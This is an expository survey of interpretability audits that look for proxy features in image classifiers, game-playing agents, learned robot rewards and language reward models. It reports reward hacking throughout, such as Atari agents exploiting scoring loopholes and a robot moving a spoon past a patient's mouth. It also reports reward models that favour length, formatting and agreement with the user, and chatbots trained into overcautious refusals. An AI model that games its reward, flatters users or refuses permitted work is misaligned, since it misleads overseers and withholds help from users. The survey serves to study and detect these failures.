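The tags, watermarks, logos and padding each occupy a small part of the image. A person can recognise them once a heat map highlights them, and an investigator can cut them out or paste them elsewhere without disturbing the object. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists similar cases from other work, such as rulers beside skin lesions, but also includes scanner properties, lighting and microphone characteristics, which have no particular place in the input.

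*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* shows that such proxies occur in COVID-19 X-rays. It uses networks that each test for one shortcut. If a network can distinguish positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A network that used sharpness could produce a heat map bright along the ribs and the edges of the lungs, which a radiologist might find reassuring. Kauffmann and colleagues met a similar difficulty with an industrial defect detector that relied partly on fine-grained noise across the whole picture.

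It is therefore unclear whether most proxies are small and local or whether investigators just notice the ones that are. Published case studies cannot settle this, because each starts from a proxy that somebody found. Measuring how often heat maps miss a proxy would require a complete list of the proxies in a model, and nobody has one for a model trained on natural images.

To test the separability scores against a known proxy, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each network. They then coloured all the test images to see which networks had learned to use the colour, and compared the results with the scores. The scores identified most of the networks that relied on colour. But the network trained with coloured eights had a score close to zero, even though it often mistook other coloured digits for eights.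 An auditor who inspected only the high-scoring classes would have missed it.

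## Audits of learned reward functions and game-playing agents

Reward functions and policies are easier to audit in video games and small simulated worlds than in everyday use. The program that runs a game computes the true reward, so researchers can compare it with what a model has learned. They can also alter the game and see how the model responds.

### Missing goals in a gridworld

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues used such games to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions, which they believed no one had done before. They trained reward models to predict a game's own reward from the recorded play of an expert policy. This should be easier than learning from people's noisy judgements, so errors here suggest that reward models will also make errors in harder cases.

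Their simplest game is a grid of 11 by 11 squares with one goal, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 when it reaches the goal and covers it, and 0 for any other move. The reward model receives two pictures, one from before the move and one from after. The game's code finds the goal in the first picture and checks whether the agent covers it in the second, so a model that worked the same way would be sensitive to both. But the gradients were far larger for the second picture than for the first. (The researchers used raw gradients because integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values had performed poorly in their trials.)

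The researchers guessed that the model had learned another rule: output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This rule matches the true reward throughout the training data, because the goal only disappears when the agent stands on it. To tell the two apart, the researchers made transitions by hand that the game never produces. With no goal on the grid, the model output about 1, where the true reward is 0. With two goals, one of which the agent had just reached, it output about 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it output a large negative number, which the guessed rule does not predict. A function that starts at 1 and falls as more goals come into view would fit all three results. The gradients showed which picture mattered, but the researchers needed the handmade transitions to work out how the model used it.

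### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward models on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, using the last four frames as input. For these models, they used occlusion, blurring parts of the input. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the predicted reward was usually most sensitive to the ball. In Seaquest, it was most sensitive to the score display.

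Seaquest and Breakout both display a score, but Seaquest updates it in the same frame as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The Seaquest model could therefore predict the reward from any change in the score's pixels, without reading the digits, but the Breakout model could not. The researchers confirmed this by removing the score from the display, which left the Breakout model's output unchanged and made the Seaquest model's much noisier. The researchers recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, because real tasks rarely display the reward.

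### Wrong rewards that train good policies

Both flaws did less damage than one might expect. Michaud and colleagues tested the gridworld reward model in a version of the game with goals in both corners. Its outputs were wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because reaching one goal hides it and leaves only the other in view, so the model still rewards that move more than any other.

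The researchers also describe how the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed every goal when the agent touched it. With no goal visible, the reward model would output 1, so a policy trained on it would head for the object and never earn any true reward. Whether the flaw matters therefore depends on what the policy can do, which a heat map of the reward function does not show.

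The Atari results are similar. The table gives the true return (total reward) of policies trained for 10 million steps. The reward models had learned with the score visible.

| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

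Hiding the score reduced the return of the policy trained on the Seaquest reward model by 24 percent and that of the policy trained on the Breakout reward model by 37 percent. Based on the heat maps, one would expect only the Seaquest policy to do worse. Returns also fell for the policies trained on the true reward, so part of the loss was unrelated to the reward models. The policies themselves may have used the score, or the results may have varied between runs.

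Michaud and colleagues concluded that reward functions may need different interpretability methods from policies, because many changes to a reward leave the best policy untouched. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, built a method on this fact. They replace the learned reward $r$ with an equivalent one that is easier to read,

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

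where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the rate at which future rewards lose value, and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Over a whole episode, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Only the starting state's number remains, and the policy has no influence over that. The program then searches for the $\Phi$ that makes $r'$ as sparse or as smooth as possible.

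When Jenner and Gleave disguised a simple gridworld reward in this way, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy. They argue that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, since this kind of disguise cannot account for it. An auditor would still have to check whether those errors change a policy's behavior. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) presents another method for explaining reward models after training. It works for any type of reward model, while some earlier techniques required a linear one.

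### Wrong causes in rewards learned from preferences

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons, in which someone sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Reward models for text learn in the same way. The standard formula for the probability that attempt $B$ beats attempt $A$ is

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of the two attempts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

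In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested reward learning from preferences on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward, so the comparisons contained no human error. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

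| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward given to first policy | Learned reward given to second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the reward models were at fault, because in all three tasks they scored the worse policy above the successful one. If the reward had been good and training had merely failed to optimise it, the successful policy would have scored higher.

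In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but in the training data high reward was slightly correlated with fast rotation. The gradient for rotation speed was positive but small, yet the arm spun fast enough to collect a large reward, just as 0.01 per word let a long wrong answer win in the small reward model for text. Tien and colleagues therefore plot each feature's range next to its gradient. When they removed rotation speed and the other irrelevant features from the input and retrained the reward model, the policy improved greatly.

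The same remedy did not help in Feeding, where the proxy was a relevant feature used in the wrong way. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Along this axis, the true reward contains $-|d|$, which rises until the spoon reaches the mouth and then falls. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where $-|d|$ equals $d$. The reward model learned something close to $d$, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A heat map showing only the size of each gradient would highlight the distance from spoon to mouth, as a designer would want. The error is in the gradient's sign, which should become negative past the mouth but stays positive.

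High test accuracy was again little guarantee of a good policy. When the comparisons were noisy, reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and scored 98.5 percent. Tien and colleagues also penalised the policy for straying from the training data, but it exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

The gradient maps explain these failures well, but the researchers made them from the behaviour of policies they had already trained. An auditor who examined the reward model before policy training would have seen a small gradient for rotation speed and might not have guessed that an arm would spin so fast. These results therefore support using gradient maps more for diagnosing failures than for predicting them.

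### Loopholes in the score

Policies can go wrong even when the reward model is accurate. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right during training, so agents may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Other policies maximize the reward as specified by exploiting a mismatch between the reward and the game's intended goal.

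Lapuschkin and colleagues found a policy of this second kind in Atari Pinball, where their network scored better than human players. After long training, its heat maps highlighted a few pixels around high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the levers a player uses to hit the ball. The researchers then looked at the games that had produced these maps and saw that the agent moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier. It then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, scoring without end and without needing the flippers. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few strong nudges, but the Atari version allowed them.

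This is a plain case of reward hacking, since the score was the specified reward and the agent maximised it without playing pinball. The heat maps drew attention to the right games, but anyone who watched one of those games closely could have seen the trick. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues report that ordinary agents scored well by punching monkeys and did not complete the level. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the agents they had designed completed the level.

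### Agents with planted hints

Heat maps are more useful when an agent's behaviour doesn't show what it relies on. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) created such a case in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most likely take. They trained one set of agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. A control set got the same training with random values in the hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them.

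They then made heat maps with the same kind of occlusion, scoring each pixel by the change in the agent's output:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I_{ij}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\pi(I)$ is the list of scores the policy gives to the possible actions, and $I_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur centred on pixel $(i,j)$. In all three games tested, the maps clearly separated the agents that used the hints from the controls.

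The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without heat maps, 48 percent chose the agent that relied on hints and 35 percent chose the control. With heat maps, 26 percent chose the agent that relied on hints and 58 percent chose the control. About two in five students still chose wrongly or could not tell, even though the proxy was a bright spot outside the playing area.

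Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to find out why some agents played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to follow the cleared corridors as a proxy for their own position and ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them.

### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent in the Atari version moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that, in its own version of the game, agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an additional cue.

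Delfosse and colleagues found strong evidence of reliance on a proxy feature in the Atari game Pong. Their agents first extract objects and the distances between them, then choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99 percent, and because the ball flickers on screen, the paddle may have been the more reliable cue.

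To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both their own agents and ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. The unfamiliar images might by themselves confuse a network, but Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible and behaves differently, for example by standing still after returning the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their agent's inputs and retrained the agent, it could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent.

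Heat maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but nobody could tell from them that the agent was using it to locate the ball. As with the spoon in Feeding, the map showed a plausible feature but not how the agent used it.

Greydanus and colleagues got a different map for another Pong agent, which attended to almost nothing but its own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that it had memorised a winning sequence against a predictable opponent. That is possible, but the map has at least two other explanations. The ball and the opponent's paddle carry nearly the same information, so blurring only one of them may change little. The agent also had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame, so the agent could still have worked out the ball's position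 from earlier frames.

### The case against heat maps of agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers had been reading too much into heat maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

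They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. The best known concerned Breakout, where strong agents dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball around behind them. Heat maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the maps should highlight a tunnel anywhere in the wall in the same way. When Atrey and colleagues shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting around the tunnel changed considerably, so it depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

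Their second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the score display was often as bright in the heat maps as the player's figure. They reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down. Each change affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, and some hurt its score much more than others. The brightness of the score display hardly changed and correlated only weakly with the loss of points. In the third test, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship. Moving the enemies closer or farther made no clear difference either.

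Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish them. The other audits mostly support this, but they also suggest that the maps are better at showing which parts of the input a model uses than how it uses them. Editing the input supported claims that a model used a particular part of it in the gridworld, in Seaquest and, judging by the loss of points, in Amidar. An auditor looking for proxies would count the Amidar score as a successful find. But the tunnel explanation of how a model used its input failed its test, and the maps of Pong made a bad strategy look like a good one.

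The idea of hiding the opponent in Pong came from a readable decision tree, a kind of model that most developers do not use. The maps gave no reason to try it.

### What has followed

Some researchers now edit the game itself instead of using heat maps. Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the original, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stand still. They tested people and agents on one variation of each of 15 games. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 games. The most robust of the standard neural network agents lost more than half its performance in 10 games, and the others did worse. Blüml and colleagues take this as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. A drop in performance shows that the agent depends on something that changed, but it does not identify what, and some agents may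 simply cope badly with unfamiliar scenes. A heat map could help narrow down the possible causes.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make attribution maps more reliable. They add up the scores of all the pixels in each object, average these totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeat this throughout training. Because the inputs never change, a shift in the scores must come from the network, not from an object's size or colour. They also compare agents trained with different rewards, repeat the analysis with other attribution methods, and check the results against behaviour. They report finding unintended strategies caused by the reward and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses. They accept that the scores alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so behavioural tests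 are still essential. A total for each object would also not show that a Pong agent was using the paddle to find the ball.

Attribution methods for agents also lack a realistic test with known answers. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the experiment where they had inserted the hints themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that reproduces 64 games exactly and supplies approximate gradients, so that researchers can compare an attribution with the known workings of the machine. So far they have shown this for the path from joystick to screen. The console is much more complicated than a gridworld, but it is still designed by hand, and a method that explains it correctly could fail on a neural network that has learned to play its games.

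## Which cues earn reward in language reward models

Chatbot developers rely on a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, because no program computes the true reward for a helpful answer the way a video game's program can. An auditor has to study the reward model to find out which cues raise its score.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to predict text. They replace its last layer, which scores every possible next word, with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train the model on prompts $x$ for which a person has chosen one answer, $y^+$, and rejected another, $y^-$. The probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ comes from the formula that Tien and colleagues used for their simulated robots, known as the Bradley-Terry formula. It can be written more compactly as

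$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs. The small reward model for text gave 4 to the correct answer A and 5 to the long wrong answer B, so the formula gives A a 27 percent chance of being chosen. If the person chose A, the loss for this pair is 1.31, and training would reduce it by raising the weight on correctness or lowering the weight on length. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change it, and a negative reward does not necessarily mean that an answer is bad.

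Anything that helps predict which answer a person chose lowers the loss, whatever the person's reason for choosing it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which people chose the longer answer 56 to 63 percent of the time. If a reward model could use only which answer was longer, and people chose the longer one 60 percent of the time, the loss would be lowest when the longer answer got ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, more reward than the shorter one.

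Web addresses are a stronger cue in a dataset of human preferences released by the AI company Anthropic. A commenter on the forum LessWrong counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained "https://" and 199 in which only the chosen one did. By the same calculation, a model with no other information would subtract about 1.6 from an answer's reward for containing a web address, even a correct and useful one. Reward models can also learn to reward agreement with the user, if raters tend to choose answers that share their opinions. A model with better evidence could in principle rely less on such cues, but Wang and colleagues report that reward models turn the mild imbalance in length into a strong correlation between length and reward.

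*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn: a long one with bold text that credits an invented "autumn hormone", and a short, correct one. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is almost a tie, with a 50.4 percent probability that the false answer is preferred. The small difference still matters when developers use the reward model to label new training pairs, because they keep only the order of the two scores.

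### Scoring every token as an answer

An auditor can search for cues without suspecting any in advance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model processes as one unit. The vocabularies had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the underlying language model.

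Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other had "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this probably happened because such words often occur in unsafe answers that raters rejected.

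They compared the reward models with people using 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of people, things and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items for the visitors, and about 6,600th on average across the reward models. The visitors are unlikely to represent people in general. But the reward models also disagreed with each other. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between the models and the visitors, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

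Frequent words also tended to score higher. This effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, all ten for the "best thing" question and seven for the "worst thing" question. Part of the reason is that positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Word frequency is therefore a plausible proxy feature, perhaps left over from training to predict text, but the evidence varies greatly with the question asked.

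The search is exhaustive only for one-token answers, which chatbots seldom give. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in slightly longer answers that they built by optimisation. Testing cues such as length, headings and agreement with the user requires whole sentences, and there are far too many possible sentences to score them all.

### Measuring a suspected cue

An auditor who already suspects a cue can test it directly by varying it while holding the correctness of the answer fixed. The RM-Bench benchmark does this for style. It has a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as bold text and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. *SteerRM* (Sun,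 Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models, which averaged 88 percent accuracy on Easy, 74 on Normal and 46 on Hard. Guessing would give 50 percent, so style outweighed correctness more often than not in the Hard comparisons.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured several cues in five reward models. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they more often scored an incorrect answer above a correct one.

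Hedging also lowered reward. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. To test whether the models favored agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models gave the wrong suggestion the highest reward in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

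To test whether they could remove a cue, Fein and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations for padded answers and subtracted the average for concise ones to get a direction for length. They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's activations, much as Anders and colleagues did with image networks. In the oldest reward model, this reduced the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark hardly changed, falling from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. They also had the reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. Removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation with length from 0.076 to 0.007 but raised the share of correct picks only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, so the length cue had done little harm in this test.

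Agreement with the user was harder to remove, as the same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as reducing agreement with right ones. This may be because the activations that represent agreement also help the model recognise a correct answer.

Shinoda and colleagues counted five cues in each answer (length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the question), found the individual neurons whose activations correlated most with each count, and fixed those neurons at their median values. For the reward model FsfairX, this raised accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter from 77.93 to 78.02 percent, while subtracting a penalty for length raised it to 85.12 percent. A neuron's activation can correlate closely with length without having much effect on the reward, so correlation with a cue is a weak basis for choosing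 which neurons to edit. However, labels from the edited reward models usually produced better chatbots, without the losses on other measures that the length penalty often caused.

### Dividing the reward among internal features

The tests above start with a cue that somebody has named. A sparse autoencoder can instead supply a list of candidates. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a sum of many internal features, few of which are active at once:

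$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction errors and either penalises or caps the number of active features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example as "restates the question".

The reward is easy to divide among these features if the autoencoder is applied just before the last layer. That layer only multiplies the activations by fixed weights $w$ and adds a constant, so

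$$r \approx c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i, \qquad \omega_i = w^{\top}d_i.$$

The contribution of feature $i$ is $\omega_i f_i$. Because the formula is linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values would give the same scores with a baseline in which every feature is inactive. The scores satisfy completeness except for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Computing the scores is therefore almost trivial, and the harder problem is deciding which of the thousands of features are proxies.

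### IR³: features that contribute unusually much to hacked answers

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditors who can sample a chatbot's answers but cannot access the reward model that trained it. The auditors first reconstruct the reward from the chatbot's behaviour. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained chatbot and four from the version before reward training, then train a new network to score the trained chatbot's answer highest. With 50,000 comparisons, the reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the five reward models used in the original training. New chatbots trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the original chatbots, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.

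The reconstruction shows what reward training changed in the policy, so it will not include a cue that the original reward model favours but the policy never exploited.

Beigi and colleagues then divide the reconstructed reward among sparse features and collect a set $D$ of answers that they know to be hacked, meaning that they earn high reward but behave badly. For each feature, they compute the average contribution on these answers:

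$$\bar H_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \omega_i f_i(x,y).$$

A high average is not enough to incriminate a feature, because some features contribute a lot to every answer. They therefore compare the average with the feature's normal role. With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the mean and standard deviation of its contribution over the autoencoder's training data, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

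$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

A feature is flagged if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2, meaning its average contribution on hacked answers is more than two standard deviations above normal. The figures in this example are invented.

| Feature | Normal average | Normal standard deviation | Average on hacked answers | $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
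| Repeats earlier sentences | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The first feature adds more reward to the hacked answers, but only the second is flagged, because only its contribution is unusual.

The threshold is strict enough to miss real differences. With 100 hacked answers, chance alone would move the average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A feature half a standard deviation above normal would be far outside that range, but the method still wouldn't flag it. The method could therefore miss a proxy spread thinly over many features, even if the proxy's total effect on the reward was large.

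For a chatbot that training had made long-winded, the method flagged 22 features. Another language model labelled them, and they fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious chatbot, the method flagged 19 features for refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

Beigi and colleagues then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked answers. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random hacked answer above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The simple rule differed between cases, and for long-windedness it was answer length.

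| Type of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test with a known true reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long-winded answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The features had the smallest advantage over the simple rule for long answers, where an auditor would do fairly well just by counting words. They helped more with excessive caution, which is harder to count.

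The researchers tested whether the flagged features mattered by retraining the chatbots, either dropping those features from the reward or subtracting their contribution as a penalty. The first two columns of results come from the synthetic test, the third from the long-winded chatbot, and the last from the overcautious one.

| Training | True reward | Excess of proxy reward over true reward | Answers both longer and worse than alternatives | Harmless requests refused |
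|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% |
| Original reward with length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 32% | 16.8% |
| Flagged features dropped | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% |

With the penalty, the overcautious chatbot also refused slightly more of the genuinely harmful requests, 91.2 percent compared with 89.8 percent without it, so the improvement did not come from making it refuse all kinds of requests less often.

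### Causal Reward Adjustment: features that differ between hacked and normal steps

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. A search program generates several possible next steps and keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, so a wrong step with a high score can displace a correct one. One reward model gave 0.973 to a step that required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5. Such steps occurred in 49.5 percent of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

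Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of two reward models, using more than 190,000 solution steps. They labelled steps as hacked if they were wrong but scored highly, and all others as normal. For each feature $j$, they compared its average activation in the two groups with a t-statistic:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j - \bar b_j}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(a_j)/m + \operatorname{var}(b_j)/n}}.$$

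Here $a_j$ is the feature's activation on the $m$ hacked steps and $b_j$ is its activation on the $n$ normal ones. A bar marks the mean, and var is the variance. They selected features with a t-statistic above 4 or below −4.

Unlike the rule in IR³, this rule depends on the number of examples. With 100 steps in each group, a feature must differ by about 0.57 standard deviations to be selected, but with 10,000 in each group, a difference of 0.06 is enough. This rule also measures how active a feature is, while IR³ measures how much reward it contributes. If wrong steps with high scores were especially common in geometry, a feature for triangles could pass the test without affecting the score.

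To correct the reward, Song and colleagues set the selected features to a range of typical values, compute the reward for each, and average the results, weighting each by how common its value is. In one problem, the reward for a step that confused a triangle's area with its perimeter fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the correct answer. Average accuracy across three policies and two reward models rose from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on the easier GSM8K.

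They also edited random features as a control, which the IR³ experiments did not do. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps, while editing random features had almost no effect. This supports the selection, but many random features may have little influence on any score, so features as active as the selected ones would have been a stricter comparison.

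It is less clear whether the selected features stand for recognisable concepts. Song and colleagues show the training process for only one layer, where about 3,600 features were still active at once at the end of training. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 100. With so many active, a person would struggle to say what any one feature contributes.

Both methods need labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, but acknowledge that collecting them requires some prior knowledge of what the hacking looks like. The methods can therefore break a known hack into parts that nobody had listed, such as restatement and needless caveats, but they cannot detect a kind of hack that is missing from the examples. Comparing hacked examples with ordinary ones is also a weakness, because hacked examples have high rewards by definition, so features that raise the reward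 for good reasons may also be more active in them. Comparing them with good answers that earned equally high rewards would help to separate those features from the ones specific to hacking.

### Searching without labelled hacks

Sun and colleagues used matched pairs instead of labelled hacks. They generated 500 answers with Markdown formatting, made copies without it, and selected the ten features that the formatting activated most strongly and consistently. Most of the leading candidates were in early layers, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. Switching off the ten features raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on the Hard comparisons, and lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy and 1 point on Normal. One would expect the Hard and Easy results from removing a cue that misleads on Hard comparisons and helps on Easy ones.

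Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain answers, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48 and 60 percent. They conclude that debiasing requires sparse features. This seems too strong, because Fein and colleagues removed a single direction for length with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every answer, formatted or not, which shifts all the activations without removing the differences between them.

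*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early study that Logan Riggs posted on LessWrong, examined a reward model without needing labelled hacks or matched pairs. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on the Anthropic preference data. Riggs used autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of six layers. Removing every feature to test it would have taken too long, so Riggs first estimated each feature's effect on the reward with a four-step version of integrated gradients, then removed the top 300 one at a time to measure their actual effects.

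The search found features for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses, all of which lowered the reward, and features for thanks and apologies, which raised it. Riggs confirmed several by writing new answers. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France increased its reward, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Removing the matching features usually eliminated only part of the difference in reward, so other features must have responded to the same words. Riggs could not use the features for film titles and famous names to write answers that changed the reward as expected.

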